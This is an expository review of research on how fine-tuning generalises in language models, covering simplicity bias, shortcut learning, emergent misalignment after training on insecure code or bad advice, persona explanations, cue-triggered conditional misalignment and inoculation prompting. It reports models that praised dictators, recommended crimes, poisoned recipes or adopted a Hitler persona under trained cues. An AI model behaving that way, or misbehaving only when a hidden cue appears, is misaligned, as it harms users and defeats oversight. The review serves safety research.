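How simple a rule is for a network also depends on what the network has already learned. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) gave a network a preference for short logical rules, such as "green or triangle". They trained it on 10,000 small concepts, adjusting its starting weights so that it could learn a new concept in a few updates.

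On a standard categorisation task with nine training objects, this network's answers closely matched people's (R² = 0.95). A network with the same design but random starting weights gave every object a 52% chance of belonging to the category. So earlier training can give a network a preference that affects how its weights change as it learns from new examples, even though the loss scores those examples in the same way. However, the researchers designed their training to produce this preference, which ordinary pretraining does not aim to do.

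Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned ordinary language models on invented facts about a fictional novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. All the European places had the same animal, for example a crab, and all the Asian places had another, but the training text did not state this pattern. A model could memorise the animal for each place or learn which animal goes with each continent. The continent rule covers all the training pairs and also applies to places outside the training set.

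Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, so the researchers could tell which rule it had learned only by testing it on new places. For example, they tested whether a model that had learned that Paris has a crab would also choose a crab for Munich, which is on the same continent. They repeated the test with 70 relations and eleven models.

The best predictor of generalisation was how easily a linear classifier could read the original fact, such as the continent, from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across relations, this measure's correlation with generalisation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for four other factors, including how well the model could state the original facts. A model could correctly state that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use this fact when learning about crabs.

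The study did not change how the models represented continents, so it can't prove that the representation caused the generalisation. But its results fit the idea that fine-tuning tends to extend a behaviour along distinctions that are already easy to read in the network. If so, two models with different pretraining could learn different rules from the same dataset.

### Shortcuts

Simplicity bias can also favour a rule that the developer did not intend. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. Some models could read all the working so far, while others could read only the part for the current subproblem.

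In six versions of the task, the researchers added a shortcut to the worked steps. In one version, a value from an earlier step always equalled the final answer during training, so a model could copy it instead of calculating. In the test expressions the two values differed, so copying and calculating gave different answers. The two rules are therefore not nested.

| What the model could read | Accuracy with the link intact | Accuracy with the link broken |
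| --- | --- | --- |
| All the working | 99.7–100% | 0.3–14.7% |
| Current subproblem only | 90.3–100% | 86.0–99.7% |

When the link was broken, the models that read everything gave the shortcut's answer in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the version. They had learned the shortcut, which their near-perfect accuracy under training conditions had not revealed. The other models did not learn it because it was not in the text they could read.

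Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to description length, because the shortcut is a shorter rule that fits the same data. But they added the shortcuts themselves and did not measure how simple each rule was for the trained networks. The experiment shows that networks readily take such shortcuts when available, but it doesn't establish that they do so because the shortcuts are shorter.

Their paper also describes two hypothetical cases in which the rules are truly nested. A preference for simplicity favours the narrow rule in one case and the broad rule in the other. In the first, the intended rule accepts any block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training data covers every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two strings fits the data and can be shorter than the general rule. A learner that prefers short descriptions would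 then choose the list and reject 000111.

The other case involves networks of linked points, with two points marked in each network. In the positive examples, all the points form a single ring and the marked points lie exactly opposite each other. In the negative examples, the marked points lie on separate rings. The intended rule is that the marked points must be opposite each other, but "the marked points are connected" also fits and is simpler. The same learner would now choose this broader rule and accept many arrangements that the intended rule excludes.

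We therefore can't predict from a simplicity bias alone whether a network will generalise narrowly or broadly. A network does not store its rules as English phrases, so "give bad advice" is not necessarily simpler for it than "give bad medical advice", even though the phrase is shorter. Which rule needs the smaller change to the weights may depend on whether the model learned a general way of answering badly during pretraining, such as playing a character who gives bad advice on everything.

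## Why harmful fine-tuning on one subject can spread to others

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful behaviour in many unrelated areas after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one area. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice can also cause it, as can some kinds of reinforcement learning.

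### The insecure-code experiment

In the training data, users asked for ordinary help with code, and the responses contained flaws they hadn't requested. The examples therefore fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user".

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. The effect also largely disappeared when the prompts asked for the same insecure code for a harmless educational purpose, such as a security course. The responses in the two insecure-code datasets were nearly identical, but the apparent reason for writing them differed, so flawed code does not make a model broadly misaligned by itself.

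To measure the effect, the researchers asked open-ended questions and had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded garbled text. Nadaf reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

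A single rate can mislead in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate also depends on the judge and the threshold, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave quite differently. A model that looks safe on ordinary questions may still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue from its training data.

Other researchers have reproduced the contrast between insecure and secure code. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), GPT-4.1's average alignment score fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code but was 94 after training on secure code. The score of another model in the study, Qwen3, fell from 93 to 61 with insecure code and to 82 with secure code, so part of its fall came from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

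The educational control has been harder to reproduce. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the opposite of the expected result. Minor features of the data can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length.

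### Evidence about an author, or a by-product of training

Nadaf sets out two explanations for the spread. On the *inference account*, the training data are evidence about who is writing. A pretrained model has learned to predict text by all kinds of authors, and it applies what it infers about the current author to every subject. If fine-tuning changes that inference, the model's answers change on all of them.

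An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that 98% of authors are careful, 1.5% give bad advice on everything and 0.5% give bad advice only on medicine. Careful authors give a bad medical answer 1% of the time, and the other two kinds always do. After two bad medical answers from the same author, the probability that the author is careful falls to about 0.5%. The author is then three times as likely to give bad advice on everything as to give it only on medicine, so a question about cars has about a 75% chance of getting a bad answer.

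More bad medical answers would not change the odds between an author who gives bad advice only about medicine and one who gives bad advice more generally. How far the bad advice spreads therefore depends on the prior, which here reflects how often each kind of author appears in pretraining text. A single bad answer about money, however, would rule out the author who is bad only at medicine.

The same reasoning explains the result of the educational control. If a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, a careful author is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the probability that the author is careful stays at 98%.

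According to the *accumulation account*, the spread is a by-product of many small weight updates. Training changes whichever weights help produce the bad medical answers. Some of those weights also affect answers about cars or crime, so those answers change too. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a representation of an author.

*Follow the Gradient* also describes earlier work arguing that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and has a lower loss. Ideal versions of the two would have the same loss on the training examples, so this presumably means that training can fit the examples more easily with the broad solution. Either account could explain why, because the broad solution would be easy to reach if the model already had a representation of a bad author, or if some weights happened to serve many subjects at once.

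### Tests on one model

Nadaf tried to distinguish between the accounts with experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. At each layer, the model's internal activity is a list of 5,120 numbers, or a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. If the inference account is right, some directions in this space already represent what kind of author is writing, whatever the subject.

To look for them, Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity over those words had to come from the description of the speaker.

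Nadaf repeated this for four subjects and kept the four main directions for each, which together form a small *subspace*. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker similarly across subjects before anyone had fine-tuned it to misbehave. Writing style does not explain most of this similarity, since 82% of the shared part lay outside the directions that encoded style.

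Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random direction of the same strength produced none.

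The second result is not very surprising. Nadaf chose the directions because they distinguish reckless speakers from cautious ones, so strengthening them should make answers more reckless. Removing the directions is better evidence of what fine-tuning does, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. On Nadaf's measure, the model's success at that task fell from 90% to zero, so there was little bad behaviour that could spread to other subjects. As Nadaf acknowledges, the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

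Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The subspace may matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it, or the later intervention may be weaker.

Nadaf also compared the first weight update from insecure code with the first update from its educational version. The insecure version did more to favour misaligned answers over aligned ones on 69% of the 75 groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared. Measured by direction alone, an update from ordinary, harmless chat moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the insecure code did. Much of the early movement therefore had nothing to do with bad intent, a result that accumulation explains more easily.

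### Spreading bad data over more subjects

The accounts also differ on what happens when a developer divides a fixed amount of bad data among several subjects. The inference account implies that this should increase the spread, because an author who gives bad advice on medicine, money, sport and code is unlikely to be good at everything else. Nadaf takes the accumulation account to predict the opposite, because each subject gets less data and the separate updates can interfere.

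Nadaf trained a model on bad data from four subjects and measured how much this raised the probability of a set of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For comparison, Nadaf trained a separate model on each subject's share of the data and added the four sets of weight changes together. Nadaf also trained a model on the same amount of harmless data from four subjects.

| Training | Average rise in log-probability of misaligned answers |
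| --- | --- |
| Bad data on four subjects, trained together | 128.2 |
| Bad data on four subjects, trained separately and then added | 115.6 |
| Harmless data on four subjects | 115.2 |

Training on the four subjects together had the largest effect, as the inference account predicts. Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more subjects increases the harm. Yet harmless data produced about 90% of the same rise, so little of it was specific to bad data. When Nadaf also accounted for the increased probability of *aligned* answers, training on the four subjects together had a smaller effect than training on them separately, though still a larger effect than training on harmless data.

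The judged answers are also inconclusive. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, versus an average of 15.4% for single-subject models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A model trained only on code and finance gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time.

Even a clear increase would not rule out accumulation. Updates from four subjects reinforce what the subjects have in common and partly cancel where they differ. This is why the shared part of the answer grew first in the simplified networks that Rubruck and colleagues studied. A model could learn "answer badly" from mixed data in the same way, without representing an author.

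### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a more specific version of the inference account. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, as the model's default persona. Training the model to give a particular response to a prompt should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way to that prompt.

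A programmer who adds security flaws without being asked is probably malicious or careless, while one who adds them for a class is being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school play.

Their model predicts that an AI model that learns one trait should also show other traits of the same kind of character, even when the traits are harmless and concern unrelated subjects. The accumulation account does not obviously predict this. Marks and colleagues cite an AI model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century.

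They also expect a model to be able to learn a character from a description alone. In an experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although the training included no examples of this.

Some behaviour does not resemble any recognisable character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then immediately yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. This explanation may be right, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because any odd answer can count as a failed attempt to play a character. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

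Evidence from inside the networks gives the theory some support. Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* to break a network's activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. As Marks and colleagues recount, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature increased misaligned behaviour, and weakening it reduced that behaviour.

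*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Models fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while models fine-tuned on good answers on the same subjects almost never did. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62% without any harmful fine-tuning. That feature is normally active when users try to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

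To find out where such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that activated the features most. The top results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The four models' pretraining data is not public, so these results show only what kind of text may have shaped the features.

Further training on such text mostly did not cause emergent misalignment, although it might be expected to if the features come from that text. When Vetter and colleagues turned the human-written documents into responses to prompts and trained models on them, the most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time and incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.4%, with fewer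 than 10% of answers incoherent. In the same model, questions and answers based on random documents led to a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

Both the content and the form of the documents mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. A web story about a villain does not look like an assistant talking to a user, so it may do little to suggest that the assistant is a villain. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording made the difference.

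### Similarity to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data, as one would expect from ordinary generalisation. They reject the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona.

Li and colleagues measured how closely each test prompt resembled the training prompts by comparing the original model's internal activity on that prompt, before harmful fine-tuning, with its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the training data tended to draw less harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up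 to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the strongest correlation.

A general switch to an evil character should affect all prompts that leave room for evil, whether they are close to the fine-tuning data or far from it. Li and colleagues tested this by using a system prompt to tell the original models to act evil. Across four models, the correlation averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But individual models varied widely under the evil prompt, with one at −0.66 and another at +0.69.

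Format also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to requests for advice. Changing the format without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average, and the advice format caused more misalignment than the code format. If misalignment depended only on what the content revealed about the author, format should have had a much smaller effect.

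The directions that distinguish misaligned from aligned activity also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), while those learned from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results are evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset strengthens a single "evil" direction.

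These results rule out the idea that the model becomes evil everywhere. They are weaker evidence against a partial change of character, in which the new traits appear more strongly on prompts similar to the training data. Similarity also can't easily explain the result of the educational control, because the training data is still code and its distance from questions about dictators should not change much. When Li and colleagues reworded a prompt or added random tokens to it, the prompt's distance from the training data did not reliably predict how the harmfulness of the answer would change.

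### Characters that blur together

Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning may not only change which character a model plays but also damage its ability to tell characters apart. They call this damage *persona-model collapse*. It should make the model worse at playing other roles, such as a tour guide or a teacher, whereas a change to the Assistant alone should leave those roles unaffected.

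Researchers asked four models to play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values, rating 30 items from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's characters became more extreme after fine-tuning. They chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

The fine-tuned models had also become less consistent. Each model answered every item ten times in the same role, and Costa and Vicente measured how closely the answers agreed. On average, this consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so harmful content does not explain most of the loss. General knowledge scores did not clearly decline.

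Moral ratings can help distinguish collapse from a simple change of character. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. After training on insecure code, most models with no assigned role gave high ratings to nearly all the moral values, including those two. The characters that Costa and Vicente tested therefore can't account for the pattern. But the ratings come from a questionnaire, and a model may rate fairness highly while still giving harmful advice, just as a villain might.

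Costa and Vicente accept that a model can both take on a darker character and lose some of its ability to distinguish characters. To separate the two effects, they propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers in other roles. If the Assistant still became harmful, that loss of ability would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

### Training a model to contradict what it knows

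The inference account does not easily explain why fine-tuning on wrong answers would spread to other subjects when the answers could come from ignorance. Many people know little about medicine but are otherwise sensible, so a wrong medical answer should be weak evidence about an author's advice on crime or politics. It is stronger evidence if the author knew the right answer, because someone who is dishonest about medicine may also be dishonest about other subjects.

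In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's own knowledge makes a difference. They measured its *belief* in an answer by the probability it gave that answer in a multiple-choice question, and by using a simple classifier to read from its internal activity whether it represented a statement as true.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. The less plausible the answers were to the original model, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most absurd, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

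In that experiment, the answers the model believed least were also the most absurd, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing training data for the same false claim. They took twelve recent facts and created two sets of data for a false version of each. A model generated one set under instructions to assert the false claim and never admit it was false. It generated the other after reading about a world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed these prompts before fine-tuning, leaving only the resulting conversations.

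For eleven of the twelve facts, the coherent false world caused less misalignment. In both sets, models tended to be more misaligned when they still represented the true fact as true after training. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and checking the data for undesirable persona traits did not show which version would do more harm.

Similarity to the test prompts does not obviously predict this difference, because both sets used the same kinds of questions. A theory based on harmful content does not predict it either. The persona selection model can accommodate it if the character's knowledge counts as evidence, since saying something false is lying only if the speaker knows it is false. The two sets also differed in wording, so the experiment does not prove that belief caused the difference.

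### Good behaviour can spread too

If a few harmful examples can make a model behave worse on many subjects, a few good ones might make it behave better. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this *emergent alignment* in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They started with a version of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. In their tests, it gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests.

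They then fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had rewritten the safety responses to follow one of four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which emphasises duties; and virtue ethics, which emphasises character. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans.

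All eight models became much safer across a general test that included weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. Even the least successful model's rate of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points. To check whether the improvement reached new areas, Del Pinal and colleagues removed examples involving weapons from the harassment data and examples involving misinformation from the illegal-acts data. The models still improved in those categories, but the training data may have overlapped with other parts of the general test.

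A model could earn these safety scores by following a simple rule such as "refuse anything harmful", without having any ethical character. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics that had not appeared in training. Models trained on consequentialist responses tended to favour consequentialist statements over deontological ones, and those trained on deontological responses did the reverse, even when all their safety examples came from one category. The subordinate models matched their principles less well. So the training seems to have taught the models something about the reasons for refusing, at least for some of the theories.

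### Goodman's riddle of induction

Del Pinal and colleagues call a trait *projectable* to the extent that it carries over as expected to cases far from the training examples. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who posed the "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

Suppose that an object is *grue* if it is green and someone first examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined from 2050 onwards will be blue. Everyone expects them to be green, and the riddle is what justifies that expectation.

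Which rule counts as simpler depends on the concepts that the learner starts with. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise, would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman argued that people project "green" because it has become *entrenched* through long use in predictions.

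"Gives bad advice on medicine and good advice on everything else" resembles "grue" because its extra condition concerns only cases missing from the medical dataset. For a language model, pretraining plays a role similar to Goodman's record of past predictions. If the pretraining text contains many characters who are reckless in general, recklessness will be a well-established trait that fine-tuning can easily extend to new subjects. The comparison is imperfect because people who are bad at only one thing are common, while nobody describes emeralds as grue.

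This suggests that some good traits may carry over better than others, depending on how well pretraining has established them. Del Pinal and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared the four sets of principles. The model trained on virtue ethics was the safest when the examples came from many safety categories, but the consequentialist model was the safest when the safety examples were only about harassment. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of request could therefore choose principles that carry over less well to unfamiliar ones. It is unknown whether the same ranking would hold for a larger model or one with different pretraining.

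## When fine-tuned behaviour stays tied to its context

After harmful fine-tuning, a model sometimes misbehaves only when a prompt contains a *cue*, such as a topic, a format or an instruction that also appeared in the training prompts. The misbehaviour can still extend to subjects outside the training data. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may give harmful answers about marriage or politics when the cue is present, but seem normal otherwise.

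There are three main explanations for why a fine-tuned behaviour appears only when a cue is present. The cue may have been in every training example, the data may also have included harmless examples without the cue, or the training prompt may have given the model a role far from its default persona, the Assistant.

If every training prompt contains the cue, the rules "misbehave when the cue is present" and "always misbehave" fit the training data equally well. Harmless examples without the cue are evidence for the narrower rule. Without such examples, a constant cue or a distant persona can keep the misbehaviour narrow only through the model's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

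### A cue in every example

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a cue is enough to tie behaviour to its context when the training data has no contrasting examples. Saxena fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to respond only within "start" and "end" tags, and every training answer followed it. Only the answers counted towards the loss.

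Saxena then asked each model the eight selected questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, 50 times each.

| Model | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Saxena calls this *semantic containment* because, in Saxena's view, the models respond to the meaning of the cue and not just its exact wording. In a separate test, Qwen gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% when told to wrap its entire response between the tags, and 10.0% when simply told to use the tags.

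In another version of the experiment, the model was told to start its response with "it looks like a duck", and 17.5% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 23.8% with a phrase about quacking instead, and 15.0% with one that included "probably a duck".

These results show that the cue doesn't have to match exactly, but they are weaker evidence that its meaning matters. The new versions shared many words with the originals, and Saxena did not report a test with an unrelated formatting instruction, such as a request to answer in square brackets. So the model might have tied its behaviour to the words "start" and "end", or to odd formatting instructions in general.

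The fine-tuned behaviour stayed less closely tied to its context for risky financial advice than for medicine. Saxena also trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and repeated both experiments with some harmless examples that lacked the cue.

| Subject and model | With the instruction | Without it | Without it, after adding 20% harmless data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance, Qwen | 40.00% | 16.25% | 2.50% |
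| Finance, Llama | 21.25% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
| Finance, Gemma | 32.50% | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| Sports, Qwen | 25.00% | 2.50% | 0.00% |
| Sports, Llama | 8.75% | 1.25% | 0.00% |
| Sports, Gemma | 26.25% | 2.50% | 1.25% |

Saxena suggests that bad financial advice is hard to isolate in a model because financial ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge, but the experiments did not test this. The finance models also misbehaved more when the cue was present, but that doesn't fully explain the leakage. Llama's misalignment rate without the cue was about two thirds of its rate with the cue in finance, but only a seventh in sports.

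The last column contradicts Saxena's claim that mixing in harmless data "plays no role" in containment. In finance, harmless examples made a clear difference. Saxena's claim rests on the medical experiment, where containment was already almost complete, so harmless data could improve it only slightly.

The finance and sports figures are also less precise than they look. Saxena reports 400 answers per condition, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 1.25%, as it would be with only 80 answers per condition. If there were only 80, Llama's 1.25% in sports was a single answer.

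Another limit is that Saxena used only one training method, *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. This may not matter much. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe advice spread from one subject to others in much the same way with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, though they did not test whether a cue limited the spread.

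### Harmless examples for contrast

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. All the other recipes were safe. The dangerous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

The researchers then asked eight general questions, each in an ordinary and a sea-related version. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* because it appears only when a prompt contains certain cues.

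The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. With only 10% poisonous recipes, the model already gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions, and the problem grew as the share of poisonous recipes increased.

The safe recipes are evidence against "poison every recipe", but they contain nothing about boredom or money. The models therefore had to generalise both the cue, from fish recipes to the sea, and the behaviour, from poisoned food to other kinds of harm.

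In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study. They tested the models on the usual questions, with and without a system prompt requesting answers as Python strings.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
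| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. So a dataset with only 10% harmless conversation produced models that looked almost normal in the standard test. This makes sense because the test questions resemble conversations much more than coding tasks, so the harmless examples are direct evidence about how to answer them.

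The harmless data did much less to prevent misalignment in coding contexts. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the coding prompt by less than three percentage points. On some questions, misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose.

Training on harmless data *afterwards* worked better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the coding prompt. The remaining effect was real but very small, at about ten answers in 2,400.

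A similar test found some misalignment in models from the control experiment in which users ask for insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question was framed as material for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. An innocent reason for the behaviour in training can therefore trigger misalignment later, at least in some models.

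### Requesting the behaviour during training

The class-materials control is similar to *inoculation prompting*, in which a developer uses a system prompt to request the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes the prompt afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a harmless example, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after that instruction was removed, but often still used capitals.

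The researchers think this works because the instruction makes Spanish less surprising. Each training example raises the model's preference for the observed word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. If the model would start in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, the instruction reduces this effect from 0.99 to 0.10. Training then puts less pressure on the model's general habits because the instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour.

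In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, even though it doesn't mention a language. A similar prompt about Alice, who used capitals, had a weaker effect.

Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they later removed the prompt, the models showed much less broad misalignment than models trained without it. They still wrote insecure code, possibly because the prompt accounted for malice in general but not for the specific habit of writing flawed code.

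The prompt's wording mattered. A meaningless string placed in every training example did not prevent broad misalignment, and neither did a prompt that described an assistant writing code but didn't mention any errors. These results count against the idea that any constant cue will keep a behaviour tied to its context.

Inoculation can also create new cues for misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment under prompts that sounded harmless, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

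In their most striking case, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. The biographical questions all included a request for a special answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that request. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

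Training with an inoculation prompt almost eliminated the Hitler answers in most of the ten training runs, as long as the test had no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought them back. The results varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour, so a developer can't assume that every inoculation prompt will have the same effect.

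Other work has found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes trying to inoculate a model earlier in its training, using an invented word for a quarantined environment. After fine-tuning on risky advice, every tested prompt containing the word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and proposes training the model further to give its normal answers even when that prompt appears.

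Misalignment also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time once the prompt was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts caused no misalignment.

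Including written reasoning in the training answers may also help. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers that another model wrote without reasoning first, its misalignment rate under the restored prompt was 18.4%. The rate was 6.3% when the other model reasoned first but the researchers removed its reasoning from the data, and 3.1% when they kept it. Most of the reduction therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the answers themselves or their format.

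### How far the training role is from the default

Zhao and colleagues use a *persona hierarchy model* to explain why some system prompts confine a behaviour to its context better than others. They suggest that a chat model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, plus local personas for particular prompts. If the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the default and the behaviour spreads to other contexts. If it brings out a more distant persona, fine-tuning can change that persona and leave the default mostly unchanged.

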